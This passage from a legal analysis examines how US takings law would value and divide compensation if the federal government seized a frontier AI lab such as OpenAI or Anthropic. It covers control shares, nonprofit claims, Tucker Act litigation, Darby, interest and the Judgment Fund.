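The government could go further and argue from *Olson* that a court should completely exclude an event with a 5% chance of happening, because it is hardly "reasonably probable". If the court moved that 5% to the worst outcome, the lab would be worth only $242.5 billion. This would misapply the rule when buyers are already paying for the chance. The Lake of the Woods owners lost because no private buyer could have created the reservoir, whereas investors already pay $500 for a share in the lab's uncertain future. But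 if the lab were privately held and its owners had only an expert's forecast, *Olson* would seriously threaten their claim.

The court would have to value the lab on what buyers could have known when the government took it, even if everyone knew by the time of the trial which outcome had occurred. The former owners could not claim a share of the $8 trillion if the lab achieved dominance under federal control two years later, and the government could not reduce the payment to $50 billion if the lab fell behind.

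### When fear of seizure lowers the price

A government that openly plans a takeover may frighten investors into selling. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court said that compensation should neither rise nor fall because of the project that makes the taking necessary. Justice Thomas similarly wrote in *Pung*, in a separate opinion that Justice Gorsuch mostly joined, that a foreclosure cannot reduce the market value of the home the government is taking.

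The principle is hard to apply because a court must separate the bill's effect on the share price from other causes. Suppose the example lab's shares were at $500 when Congress began considering a bill to seize it and at $380 on the day of the seizure. Shares in other AI companies fell 10% over the same period. A court could infer that the lab's shares would have traded at $450 without the bill, and award $450 billion. But investors might have sold shares in the other companies because they feared those companies would be seized next. In that case, the bill would have caused part of the 10% fall, and $450 would be too low.

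The owners would also have to show when the project began. *Miller* used the date Congress committed the government to the work. If the lab's shares had already fallen to $420 when Congress passed the bill, the government would argue that the owners must bear that part of the loss. A court should use an earlier date if officials had clearly chosen the lab by then, which a speech by one senator would not show. Otherwise, officials could talk down the price before making the decision official.

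### Whether expected regulation counts

Investors also pay less for an AI company if they expect strict regulation. Suppose the example lab would be worth $425 billion under a proposed licensing law and $550 billion without it, and investors see a 40% chance that the law will pass. Its price would be $500 billion. If the government then seized the lab for an unrelated reason, both sides could object to that figure.

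The owners would want $550 billion because Congress had not passed the law. That claim is weak, since under *Olson* courts must include everything that would seriously influence the bargaining, and any sensible buyer would consider regulation. The government would want to pay $425 billion or less, arguing under *Fuller* that Congress could have reduced the lab's value without paying. That reads *Fuller* too broadly, because the ranchers in that case wanted payment for benefits they drew from federal land, while the lab's value comes mainly from its own models and customers. Under *Fuller*, the federal government also cannot pay less merely because a state could have used its own powers to reduce a property's value, so the threat of state AI laws would not help the government either.

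The market price is therefore the best measure of value, unless the licensing bill was a step toward the seizure. In that case, the rule about fear of seizure would apply, and the owners would have a good claim to the full $550 billion. *Fuller* would be more useful to the government in valuing particular assets that depend on federal permission, such as a data center on land that an agency lets the lab use under a revocable permit.

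### Military value that only a state could use

A frontier model might be worth more to the United States than to any company. Whether its owners can claim that value depends on who else could have bought the model. In *Boom Company v. Patterson* (1878), a company condemned three small islands in the Mississippi River. They were worth $300 as ordinary land, but they were well placed for a boom, a barrier that catches floating logs. The owner received $5,500 because he or others could have built a boom there too. In *Olson*, the Lake of the Woods owners received nothing for their land's value as part of a reservoir, because only governments could have created the reservoir.

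Security companies would pay for a model that is good at finding flaws in software, so that ability counts toward the lab's value. American law might leave the federal government as the only possible customer for an unusual ability to plan covert military operations, in which case the owners could claim nothing for it. *Olson* lets courts consider demand from other buyers, even ones with their own power to take property, so the owners could arguably include sales to allied governments if export rules allowed them.

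Suppose private buyers would pay $500 billion for the lab, excluding any military sales. Allied governments would pay another $20 billion for licenses the lab could lawfully sell them, and the Pentagon would pay $300 billion more for a decisive advantage over China. The owners could claim up to $520 billion, but not the Pentagon's $300 billion, even if that advantage was the government's only reason for seizing the lab.

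The lab's ordinary federal contracts are different from this special military demand. If agencies already bought $1 billion of its services a year at normal prices, a private buyer would pay something for the chance that they would keep buying. The government could answer that it was free to cancel the contracts, and that *Fuller* excludes value that depends on the government's permission. But a buyer would already have lowered its price to account for the risk of cancellation, so the owners should be able to claim the contracts' discounted value.

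## Who is paid when a nonprofit or special shares hold control

Once a court has valued a company, dividing the compensation is simple when the people who own the profits also choose the directors. But a nonprofit with about a quarter of OpenAI's stock chooses OpenAI's whole board, and whoever holds two special Anthropic shares with no claim on profits decides who sits on Anthropic's board. The government might therefore take control of either company without taking most of its stock.

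### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide control

After OpenAI reorganized on October 28, 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the for-profit company, a stake worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that, under terms Delaware's attorney general secured, the directors may not consider stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues.

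The Foundation also has a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. If the government seized the company before then, it would owe the Foundation the warrant's value on the date of the seizure. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) puts the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025 at about $140.2 billion of equity and $26.8 billion of rights to shares, which presumably include the warrant. The government would challenge the $26.8 billion figure under *Olson*, because a tenfold rise is hardly "reasonably probable".

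Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's five classes of common stock. Classes T and F have one share each.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote, which elects the other directors | None |
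| A | The public, the founders and other investors | The other 49.9% | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, except where the law requires | Same as Class A |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |

Anthropic's trust elects four of the company's seven directors, and its trustees choose their own successors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). The largest Class N holders, Amazon with 14.6% of the company's stock and Google with 13.4%, have no general vote.

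### When investors' returns are capped

OpenAI's earlier structure would have divided an award differently. When OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, it capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and said it expected lower caps for later rounds. Anything above the caps would go to the nonprofit. A first-round investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. OpenAI dropped the caps in 2025, but another developer could adopt similar ones.

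Suppose the example lab had such a rule, and an investor had paid $1 billion for 2% of the profits, capped at 20 times the investment. If the government bought the lab's assets for $1.5 trillion and the lab paid out all the money, the investor's 2% would come to $30 billion. The cap would limit the investor to $20 billion, and the other $10 billion would go to the nonprofit.

The cap also matters at the lab's actual value of $500 billion, even though 2% of that is only $10 billion. The table uses the three outcomes from the valuation example, with the probabilities that a $500 billion price implies.

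| Outcome | Chance | 2% without a cap | Investor's part with the cap | Nonprofit's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 3.2% | $160 billion | $20 billion | $140 billion |
| Ordinary success | 35% | $12 billion | $12 billion | Nothing |
| Falling behind | 61.8% | $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| **Average, weighted by chance** | | **$10 billion** | **$5.5 billion** | **$4.5 billion** |

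If the government seized the investor's stake, it would owe about $5.5 billion, because any buyer would know that most of the gains from dominance would go to the nonprofit. If the government took the lab's assets for $500 billion, and the lab distributed the money under its own rules, the investor would receive the full $10 billion. The form of the seizure would shift $4.5 billion between the investor and the nonprofit without changing the total the government pays.

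### Taking only the shares that carry control

Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million identical shares at $2 each. The government could take all of them for $200 million, or take 51% for $102 million and outvote everyone else. If separate shares carry the votes, the government needs to take only those. He expects a court to award something for Anthropic's Class T and Class F shares because control has value, but the award might be far less than the value of the company.

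Taking the Class F and Class T shares might not give the government control for long. The Class F share disappears if the company that holds it has fewer than three founders for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Founders who objected to a seizure might try to cancel the share by leaving. Taking only the Class T share would also be risky, because the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Congress could override these rules, but a statute that rewrote the charter would look more like a takeover of the company than a purchase of two shares.

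The shares' price is even less certain. A 30% control premium on Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation would be $450 billion, but a private buyer normally pays that premium to all the shareholders and gets the profits as well as the votes. Alphabet's nonvoting shares trade at a slight discount to its voting ones, as Porcaro mentions, but this discount is also a poor guide to the value of control, because Alphabet's founders control the company whichever kind the public buys.

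A court would have to determine what a private buyer could lawfully have paid the trust for its share. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that, before the public offering, Anthropic's charter allowed Class T stock to be converted into ordinary shares only if the trust consented and other shareholders approved. Trustees who exist to protect the company's mission could hardly sell a rival the power to choose a majority of Anthropic's directors, even though the rival might pay billions for it. Under *Boston Chamber of Commerce*, restrictions on an owner reduce the compensation the owner can claim.

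The public shareholders cannot easily claim the control premium instead, because they never had control. Control of Anthropic could therefore be worth hundreds of billions of dollars that no owner can claim. A court that found this unjust could depart from market value under the exception for manifest injustice, but the Supreme Court has given little guidance on what to award instead.

### The outside investors' $70 billion

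The example lab's outside investors hold 740 million shares worth $370 billion. Suppose the government pays the nonprofit $130 billion for its shares and its right to appoint the board. The outside investors' shares then fall from $500 to about $405 each, which leaves them worth about $300 billion in total. The investors probably cannot recover the $70 billion they lose.

The outside investors' first difficulty is that the government took nothing they owned. When officials take part of an owner's land, they must also pay for the resulting damage to the rest. But in *Campbell v. United States* (1924), the government took a small part of an estate, along with neighbors' land, for a nitrate plant, and the Supreme Court refused to compensate Campbell for harm caused by the use of the neighbors' land. The outside investors' loss similarly comes from the taking of someone else's property.

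The fall in the share price also looks like consequential loss, meaning harm that results from a taking but isn't part of what the government took. In *Mitchell v. United States* (1925), the Army took a Maryland family's land for a weapons testing ground. The land was especially suited to growing the corn the family canned, and they could not restart the business elsewhere. The Supreme Court allowed payment for the land but not for the lost business.

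The investors could argue that the government had in effect taken their shares too, but they would still own all of them, and a $70 billion loss is about 19%, only slightly more than the 18% that the court in *CCA Associates* found too small for a taking. Porcaro adds that investors in a public benefit corporation, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, have a weaker case because its directors may put its public purpose ahead of maximum profit. Anthropic warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests.

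That warning concerned trustees who have to serve Anthropic's stated purpose, so it has little bearing on officials who want the company to serve the government's. Anthropic's founders also own about 240 million Class A shares each, which gives them a financial reason to vote for decisions that help other shareholders. The government would have no such reason if it held only the two control shares. These are good arguments about what investors could reasonably expect, but they do not increase the loss.

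The reason for the fall would matter most.

- If investors sold because they distrusted federal management, or because researchers resigned, the $70 billion is probably consequential loss.
- If officials made the lab give the Pentagon $50 billion of computing capacity for nothing, the lab itself would have a claim for that capacity. The investors would benefit if it sued and won, although directors chosen by the government might not want to sue.
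- If officials ran the entire lab as a federal project, the investors could argue that the government had taken possession of the business and used the control shares to avoid paying for it. They would still have shares worth $300 billion, so $70 billion would be a natural measure of what they had lost.

The last argument deserves to succeed if officials stop treating the lab as a company with other owners, but not if they only replace its directors.

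The nonprofit could be in a better position than the investors. If the government took only the nonprofit's right to appoint the board and left it with its 260 million shares, those shares would also fall to about $405 each, a loss of almost $25 billion. Because the nonprofit owned both the right and the shares, it could try to recover that loss as damage to the rest of its property. Anthropic's founders could try the same argument about their Class A stock, but the government would answer that a separate company owned the Class F share.

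### What a nonprofit can claim

A nonprofit is entitled to the market value of its shares, like any other owner. It will often want more, because it may not be able to carry on its work with that money.

The leading case is *United States v. 564.54 Acres of Land* (1979). A Lutheran church body ran three nonprofit summer camps along the Delaware River. The government condemned them for a public recreation project and offered $485,400. The church wanted about $5.8 million, the cost of building equivalent camps, which was high partly because new camps would have to meet regulations that did not apply to the old ones. A jury found that the camps had a market value of $740,000.

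The Supreme Court held that market value was enough compensation for the church's camps. Other camps had been sold, so their market value was not too difficult to determine. The church could not have transferred its particular need for the camps to a buyer. It also had no duty to build new ones, so paying replacement cost might have given it money for camps that never opened. Justice Marshall recognized that the camps benefited the community, but the government does not pay commercial owners for such benefits either.

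By this reasoning, the example lab's nonprofit would receive $130 billion for its shares even if gaining control of another leading lab would cost $500 billion. It could spend the money on safety research or grants, but it could no longer decide whether the lab released a dangerous model. This outcome would be harsher for the nonprofit than it was for the church, because children can camp on other riverbanks, but there are very few frontier labs.

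*Brown v. Legal Foundation of Washington* (2003) is a greater threat to an organization like Anthropic's trust. Washington State required lawyers to pool client deposits that were too small or held too briefly to earn the client any interest after costs. The pooled deposits did earn interest, which paid for legal services for the poor. The Supreme Court assumed that the state had taken the clients' property but held, five to four, that the state owed them nothing, because they would have earned no net interest without the program. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that the interest existed and belonged to the clients, so the state should pay them its value.

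The trust receives no profits from the Class T share, and Anthropic designed the trust so that its trustees would have no financial interest in the company. If compensation depends on financial loss, the government could owe the trust nothing, which would make a seizure of control even cheaper than Porcaro expects. The trust could best reply that the clients in *Brown* had no lawful way to profit from their deposits, whereas it might have agreed to give up its rights in return for a large gift to charity. The trust would need some proof that its own rules allowed such a deal.

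A public mission therefore has a price only if someone would pay for the power that comes with it. In February 2025, a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the assets of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and its board refused. The offer suggests that a nonprofit's control can attract buyers, but it also covered the nonprofit's financial stake. It would also be weak evidence in court, because in *Sharp v. United States* (1903) the Supreme Court excluded unaccepted offers as proof of land's value, reasoning that people can easily make offers they do not mean.

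Even the price a buyer would pay for control would reflect only what control was worth to that buyer. A nonprofit that had used its votes to delay a profitable but dangerous model could not claim compensation for the accidents it might have prevented. The public would bear the loss of that protection, and nobody could sue for it under the Takings Clause.

### Lenders, employees and partners

After an asset seizure, lenders are paid first, then preferred shareholders, then ordinary shareholders. Suppose again that the example lab owes $50 billion, and that its 50 million preferred shares entitle their holders to $25 billion. The nonprofit holds only ordinary shares.

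| Who is paid | Award of $550 billion | Award of $150 billion | Award of $60 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders | $50 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Preferred shareholders | $25 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion |
| Nonprofit | $130 billion | $20.5 billion | Nothing |
| Other ordinary shareholders | $345 billion | $54.5 billion | Nothing |

The nonprofit therefore has more reason than the lenders to fight over the valuation. The lenders would settle for any figure above $50 billion.

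Some lenders can also seek compensation directly from the government. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), suppliers had liens on unfinished Navy boats, meaning a right to be paid out of the boats' value. When the builder defaulted, the government took the boats, which made the liens impossible to enforce. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the liens. A bank with a lien on the lab's chips would have the same argument if federal agents removed the chips without paying enough to cover the loan. A lender with no collateral would have only its claim against the lab.

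Employees who own shares outright would receive the same price per share as everyone else. They have a much weaker claim to payment for unvested shares, which they lose if they leave before a set date. Suppose an engineer has 10,000 vested shares and 30,000 that will vest over the next three years. If the government took all the lab's stock at $500 a share, it would owe her $5 million for her vested shares. She could ask for another $15 million for the unvested shares, but she has not yet done the work that would earn them.

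An employee with unvested shares might cite *Almota Farmers Elevator & Warehouse Co. v. United States* (1973), in which the Supreme Court held that a tenant's compensation had to reflect the likelihood that its landlord would renew the lease, because a buyer would have paid for that prospect. The comparison is weak, however, because nobody can normally buy an employee's unvested shares. She has a better chance of being paid if the government wants her to stay and replaces the shares with cash or a new award, as private buyers often do.

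Compensating holders of unvested shares could reduce what other shareholders receive. If a court set the price of the whole lab at $500 billion and counted 50 million unvested shares on top of the existing 1 billion, shareholders would receive $476 per share instead of $500. The nonprofit alone would lose about $6 billion.

A partner company can be a shareholder, a supplier and a licensee at once, and a takeover would affect each role differently. Fortune (2025) reported that the OpenAI restructuring gave Microsoft its 27% stake and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

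If the government seized all of OpenAI's shares under those terms, it would have to pay Microsoft for its 27%. The license and the cloud contract would continue, because OpenAI would still be a party to both. If the government took only OpenAI's assets and ended both agreements, Microsoft would probably recover nothing for the lost cloud sales, for the same reason Omnia recovered nothing for its steel. Microsoft would have a stronger claim for the license, because a right to use the technology resembles the wharf company's right of way across the Chamber of Commerce's land in Boston, which was a separate property interest rather than just a hope of future business.

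Many of Anthropic's suppliers have more at risk in their sales to the company than in its shares. Zinner reports that Anthropic has roughly $900 billion of commitments, nearly all for computing capacity and infrastructure. Google, Broadcom and AMD supply it with chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners, and all three bought shares alongside the public offering. If a federal manager canceled their orders, they could lose far more than they would receive from a fair price for their shares. If the government seized only the two control shares, they would be paid nothing for lost sales or for their own shares, which they would still own.

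## Where owners sue and what a court can order

An owner seeking compensation can sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award any sum but cannot order the government to return the company. To keep or recover the company, the owner must instead ask an ordinary federal court to stop the seizure, and those courts usually refuse if the owner can be paid later.

### Suing under the Tucker Act

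The Tucker Act lets the Court of Federal Claims hear claims based on the Constitution, a federal statute, a regulation or a contract with the United States, but not tort claims. According to the U.S. Code (2011), the court can add a few kinds of orders to a money judgment, such as orders to correct official records or restore someone to a federal job. None of these would require the government to return a data center or delete a copied model.

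A single Court of Federal Claims judge, sitting without a jury, decides whether the government took anything and what it was worth. The judge serves a 15-year term rather than for life. Either side can appeal to the Federal Circuit and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. An owner who claims no more than $10,000, such as someone with 20 shares of the example lab, can sue in a local federal district court instead. Larger shareholders can bring a class action in the Court of Federal Claims, but each member has to sign up.

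Owners must sue within six years of the date their claim arises, under the U.S. Code's *United States Court of Federal Claims Procedure*. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that judges must enforce this deadline even if the government does not raise it. If the seizure is sudden, the six years start that day. In a gradual takeover, the lab and the government might disagree about which federal order was the taking, so it is safest for the lab to count from the earliest one.

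Congress could also require owners to go to arbitration before they sue. Musser recommends that AI laws do this, as the pesticide law did in *Monsanto*, partly because courts would then be less likely to second-guess the amount. That might work for a disclosed dataset, but with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake in a takeover, owners would almost certainly go on to court.

### When the government files the case

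The government could instead ask a district court to condemn the property. The table compares this with a suit by the owners.

| | Owners sue under the Tucker Act | Government condemns |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Court of Federal Claims | Federal district court |
| Was there a taking? | Owners must prove it | Government concedes it |
| Who sets the price? | A judge | A jury if either side asks, unless the judge appoints a commission |
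| When owners are paid | After the final judgment | Partly at the start, if the government deposits its estimate |

Under a 1931 statute, the government can file a declaration of taking, deposit its estimate of the compensation with the court and become the owner that day. The former owners can normally withdraw the deposit while they argue for more. Suppose the government condemned a data center's land and building and deposited $8 billion, and the court later valued them at $10 billion. The owners could have withdrawn the $8 billion at the start, and the government would owe interest only on the remaining $2 billion.

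The 1931 statute covers only land, however, and most of an AI lab's value is in other assets. Congress would have to create a similar procedure for shares or model weights. It would have good reason to, because a deposit would help the owners and reduce the interest the government owes.

### Why courts rarely stop a taking

Judges see little reason to block a taking when the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. The Supreme Court reasoned this way in both *Monsanto* and the Conrail decision. The court that oversaw the Conrail transfer explained in *Regl. Rail Reorg. Act* (1975) that it had found the process fair "because, but only because" the railroads could sue under the Tucker Act.

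In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), a Pennsylvania township required owners of private cemeteries to admit the public during the day, and Rose Mary Knick had a small graveyard on her farm. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that she could sue in federal court without first seeking payment in state court. It also confirmed that there is "no basis to enjoin" a taking as long as the owner has an adequate way to obtain compensation.

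Owners have three ways around this rule. One is to show that Congress has withdrawn their right to sue for compensation, which courts are reluctant to find. In *Preseault v. ICC* (1990), a dispute over turning disused railroad routes into trails, the Supreme Court held that a general wish to keep the program cheap did not show that Congress had withdrawn the Tucker Act remedy. A law that seized AI companies and plainly barred their owners from suing would be open to an injunction. Musser writes that the Massachusetts tobacco law failed because it gave companies no way to claim compensation.

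Owners might also avoid the rule if the government demands money. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), Congress had required a former coal company to pay for retired miners' health care. Four justices thought it would be pointless to make the company pay and then sue to get the same money back. If Congress ordered the example lab to put $20 billion into a fund for displaced workers, the lab could cite that opinion.

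Owners' most promising argument is that the seizure itself is unlawful, whether or not the government pays for it. President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on April 8, 1952, to prevent a strike. The companies sued to stop him, and the Supreme Court ruled for them on June 2 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. They got their mills back in less than two months, far sooner than any court would have awarded them compensation.

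An AI lab would also argue that money cannot replace the researchers and customers it would lose. *Youngstown* supports this argument, since the Supreme Court described the steel companies' damages as "difficult, if not incapable, of measurement". But the seizure in that case was also unlawful. If Congress had clearly authorized the taking of the lab, a court would probably rely on expert witnesses to measure the losses.

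### When an unlawful seizure may not count as a taking

In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court also doubted that the steel companies could have won compensation, because earlier decisions had denied it when officials took property unlawfully. An owner might therefore be unable to claim compensation if the seizure was illegal.

One of those decisions was *Hooe v. United States* (1910). A federal agency paid $4,000 a year to rent all of a building except the basement, but used the basement too. The owners wanted $6,000 for the whole building. Congress provided $4,500 and specified that this was full compensation. The agency stayed in the basement, and the owners sued for the difference and lost. The Supreme Court reasoned that officials could not commit the government to pay more than Congress had allowed.

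The rule protects Congress's control over spending, but it could let officials seize an AI company, run it for a year and then avoid paying by admitting that the takeover was unauthorized. The Federal Circuit rejected a similar argument in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024).

The landlords in *Darby* sued over the federal ban on evictions during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had imposed the ban in September 2020 under a public health law. After the Supreme Court indicated that the law almost certainly did not permit the ban, the government argued that an unauthorized ban could not be a taking. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case.

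The Federal Circuit reversed by two votes to one. Judge Prost wrote that "authorized" does not mean "lawful" in takings cases. Officials normally bind the government if they act within the general scope of their duties and in good faith under a statute, even if they misread it, unless Congress has expressly prohibited what they did. The CDC's job was to stop diseases from spreading, no statute forbade the ban, and Congress had extended it by a month. Prost thought it unreasonable for officials to occupy property, fight for months to stay, and then refuse to pay on the ground that they should never have been there.

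The government asked the full court to reconsider, but the court refused in June 2025, in *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2025). Judge Dyk, dissenting, listed more than a century of Supreme Court statements against paying for unauthorized acts, including a footnote in the Conrail decision that quoted *Hooe*. He also cited *Entick v. Carrington* (1765), in which an English court held the King's messengers personally liable for searching a writer's home and taking his belongings without legal authority. Judge Chen agreed with Prost but found Dyk's reading reasonable and wanted the Supreme Court to settle the question.

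Dyk has the stronger quotations, but his approach would leave owners with much less recourse than Entick had. A federal statute now protects officials from being sued personally over most of what they do at work, and the law that lets people sue the government for torts excludes policy decisions. Unlike the merchant Harmony in 1851, the owners of an unlawfully seized AI lab would have little hope of recovering anything from the officer in charge.

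The Supreme Court twice extended the government's deadline to appeal, most recently to November 3, 2025, as the docket in *United States v. Darby Development Company, Inc* (2025) shows. The government then chose not to appeal, according to the California Apartment Association's *Federal government declines Supreme Court review in Darby*. *Darby* therefore binds the Court of Federal Claims, though the Supreme Court could still adopt Dyk's view in a later case.

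Under *Darby*, the owners' options depend on the legal basis for the seizure.

| Legal basis | Can owners stop the seizure? | Can they claim compensation? |
|---|---|---|
| A statute clearly allows it | Probably not | Yes |
| Officials misread a statute in good faith | Probably | Yes, for the time the seizure lasted |
| Congress expressly prohibited it | Probably | Probably not |

A seizure under the Defense Production Act would raise the question of whether officials had misread the Act or done something Congress had prohibited. The government could argue that Congress forbade such seizures when it let the Act's requisition power expire in 1953. It could cite a 1978 case in which landowners lost because Congress had twice rejected the proposed expansion of a military base. The owners would answer that letting a power expire does not prohibit its use. They should win that argument if officials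 had spent months defending the seizure as lawful.

### Claiming an illegal exaction

Owners who cannot show that a taking was authorized can claim an illegal exaction instead. People first used this claim to recover taxes, fines or fees that the law did not require them to pay. The owner has to prove that the government lacked authority, which is the same argument that might defeat a takings claim. The landlords in *Darby* made both claims, and an AI company should too.

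However, the claim works best when the government has taken money. If officials made the example lab pay $3 billion for a license that no statute required, the lab could sue to get the money back. If they seized its model weights, there would be no payment to return, and the Court of Federal Claims could not order them to return the weights. Shares are somewhere in between, because the government can sell them for cash, as it did with AIG's.

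Owners may also need a statute that entitles them to a refund. One appeals judge in the AIG case would have dismissed the exaction claim because there was no such statute, according to Midpage's *Starr International Company v. United States*. In 2020, the Federal Circuit held that Boeing did not need one to seek the return of money it had paid. That ruling would help a lab that had paid cash, but it would be less useful to one that had handed over shares or computing capacity.

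### One lawsuit at a time

28 U.S.C. 1500 bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing an owner's claim for compensation while the owner has a suit over the same claim pending in another court, such as a district court suit to stop the seizure. Congress passed the original version in 1868 to stop people from suing twice over cotton the government had seized during the Civil War. In *United States v. Tohono O'odham Nation* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the statute applies if the two suits rest on substantially the same facts, even if one seeks money and the other an injunction.

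The example lab could lose its entire claim this way. If it went to district court first and lost its final appeal seven years after the seizure, the six-year deadline for seeking compensation would already have passed.

The lab could protect its compensation claim by filing that suit first, because the Federal Circuit still follows a 1965 decision under which a later suit elsewhere does not stop the earlier one. The bar also applies only to suits by the same owner, so if the government had taken the shares of two funds, one could seek an injunction while the other sued for compensation.

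### When the evidence is secret

The government can refuse to disclose evidence that would endanger national security. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), the Navy had canceled a contract for a stealth aircraft and demanded about $1.35 billion back from the two manufacturers. The manufacturers argued that the government had withheld stealth technology they needed, but the courts could not examine that defense without exposing military secrets. The Supreme Court let the manufacturers keep the money they had received but denied them any further payment.

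If a court used that approach after a seizure, the government would keep the model and the owners would receive nothing. The owners would have a good argument that the approach should not apply to them. The Court was deciding what remedies to allow in contract disputes, and it reasoned that companies doing secret work accept the risk that a court may be unable to hear their claims. Owners of a seized company have not accepted that risk, except perhaps when the dispute concerns a model the lab built under a classified contract.

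Secrecy would matter little if the government openly seized the whole lab, because the taking would be public and the main evidence of value would be share prices and financial records. Secrecy would be a much greater obstacle if an intelligence agency copied the weights, because the lab would have to prove that the copy existed and show what the agency did with it. The judge could hold a closed trial, as in Otto Halpern's radar case, but only if the government allowed the evidence to be used there.

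### How long owners wait

Past owners have waited years for a result.

| Dispute | Government action | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimball Laundry | November 1942 | Supreme Court orders further valuation, 1949 | More than 6 years |
| Pewee Coal's first seizure | May 1943 | Supreme Court upholds $2,241.26 award, 1951 | 8 years |
| Penn Central's railroad | April 1976 | $1.46 billion settlement, 1980 | 4½ years |
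| AIG's shares | September 2008 | Shareholders' equity claims fail, 2017 | More than 8 years |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac profits | August 2012 | Supreme Court declines takings appeals, 2023 | More than 10 years |
| Eviction ban | September 2020 | Settlement talks continuing, September 2026 | 6 years so far |

The eviction case also shows that owners may settle for far less than they first claimed. More than 2,600 landlords had joined by September 2026, and they originally sought $26 billion, according to CRE Daily's *Landlord Eviction Moratorium Lawsuit Grows to 2,600*. Their lawyer told Multifamily Dive that he expected a settlement of about $1 billion. The two sides were still discussing how long the ban had effectively lasted, because crowded courts delayed evictions even after it ended.

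Interest makes up for part of the delay. Federal law normally denies prejudgment interest on claims against the government, but the Takings Clause requires it because compensation is due from the moment of the taking. *Knick v. Township of Scott* traces this principle to *Jacobs v. United States* (1933). An illegal exaction claim normally carries no such interest, which gives owners another reason to prefer a takings claim.

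The Constitution does not set an interest rate, and courts have used the yields on both Treasury and corporate bonds. At 5% a year, compounded, a $500 billion award for the example lab would grow to $670 billion in six years. But investors in AI companies expect much higher returns for the risk they take. Investors who could have earned 15% a year elsewhere would have needed about $1.16 trillion to be as well off.

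Delay harms some owners more than others. If the government seized all the lab's shares, the price would be fixed as of that day, so later staff resignations could not reduce it. If the government gave a copy of the weights to a rival, the lab would have to keep competing while it waited for compensation. It could run out of money before the trial, and its creditors would then be paid from any award before its owners. Federal law generally stops owners from selling a claim against the United States before the government has agreed to pay it, although they could still sell their shares in the company that holds the claim.

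### Whether the Treasury would pay

The Judgment Fund normally pays owners who win. Congress created this standing appropriation in 1956 so that it would not have to vote on each award, and the fund has no upper limit. It can pay an award only if the award is final, meaning that neither side will appeal, and no other federal money is legally available. According to the Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the Treasury usually processes a request within two weeks, but its computer system cannot accept a payment of $100 million or more. An agency would have to split a $500 billion judgment into more than 5,000 requests.

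The size of the judgment would be a more serious problem. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Understanding the Judgment Fund*, the fund paid about $60 billion from 2008 through 2025, including $14.2 billion in 2020, an unusually expensive year. A judgment for the example lab would be more than eight times the 18-year total.

Congress could refuse to pay a judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements* (2025) explains that Congress cannot reopen a final judgment, but it can forbid the Treasury to spend money on one. After the Civil War, Congress barred payment of certain claims by people who had supported the rebellion, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban. Such refusals have been rare. A 1933 study found that Congress had declined to fund 15 judgments in 70 years.

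That record is reassuring, but all of those judgments were far smaller than this one would be. If Congress refused to pay, the owners could go back to a district court and argue that *Knick* no longer protected the seizure, because they had no adequate way to be paid. The court might then order the company returned, but its models would be years out of date. Rather than refuse, Congress would more likely pay in Treasury bonds or press the owners to settle for less.

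A takeover law could also block payment by accident. Suppose Congress set aside $100 billion to buy the example lab, and a court awarded the owners $500 billion. Under the rules Taxpayers for Common Sense describes, an agency that has its own money for a payment cannot use the Judgment Fund, even if that money is not enough. The owners might have to wait for Congress to provide the other $400 billion. Congress should therefore specify in the law that the Judgment Fund will cover any shortfall.

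The opposite danger is that officials friendly to the owners would pay too much. The Attorney General can settle actual or threatened lawsuits from the Judgment Fund without a vote in Congress. In 2026, the administration used the fund to buy out offshore wind leases, including $765 million for one company, although nobody had filed a lawsuit. The Center for Law and Public Trust's *Patching Up “America’s Deepest Pocket”* describes bipartisan anger in May over a planned $1.8 billion fund for people who said they had been politically prosecuted. The ethics watchdog CREW's *It’s time for Congress to check the Judgment Fund’s pockets* proposes requiring the Treasury to publish details of payments at least 60 days before making them. For a seized AI company, that would give Congress time to stop a settlement that paid the owners far more than the company's market value.

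## Claims by foreign investors

Foreign shareholders in a seized AI developer could sue in the same American courts as other owners if they met one extra condition. Investors from some countries could also take the United States to international arbitration, while others would have to ask their own governments to act for them.

### Who the investors are

OpenAI's biggest foreign investor is SoftBank, a Japanese investment company. By November 2026, SoftBank had invested $64.6 billion for a stake of roughly 13%, which it valued at $99.6 billion, according to Singh (2026) in *OpenAI Is SoftBank’s Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?*.

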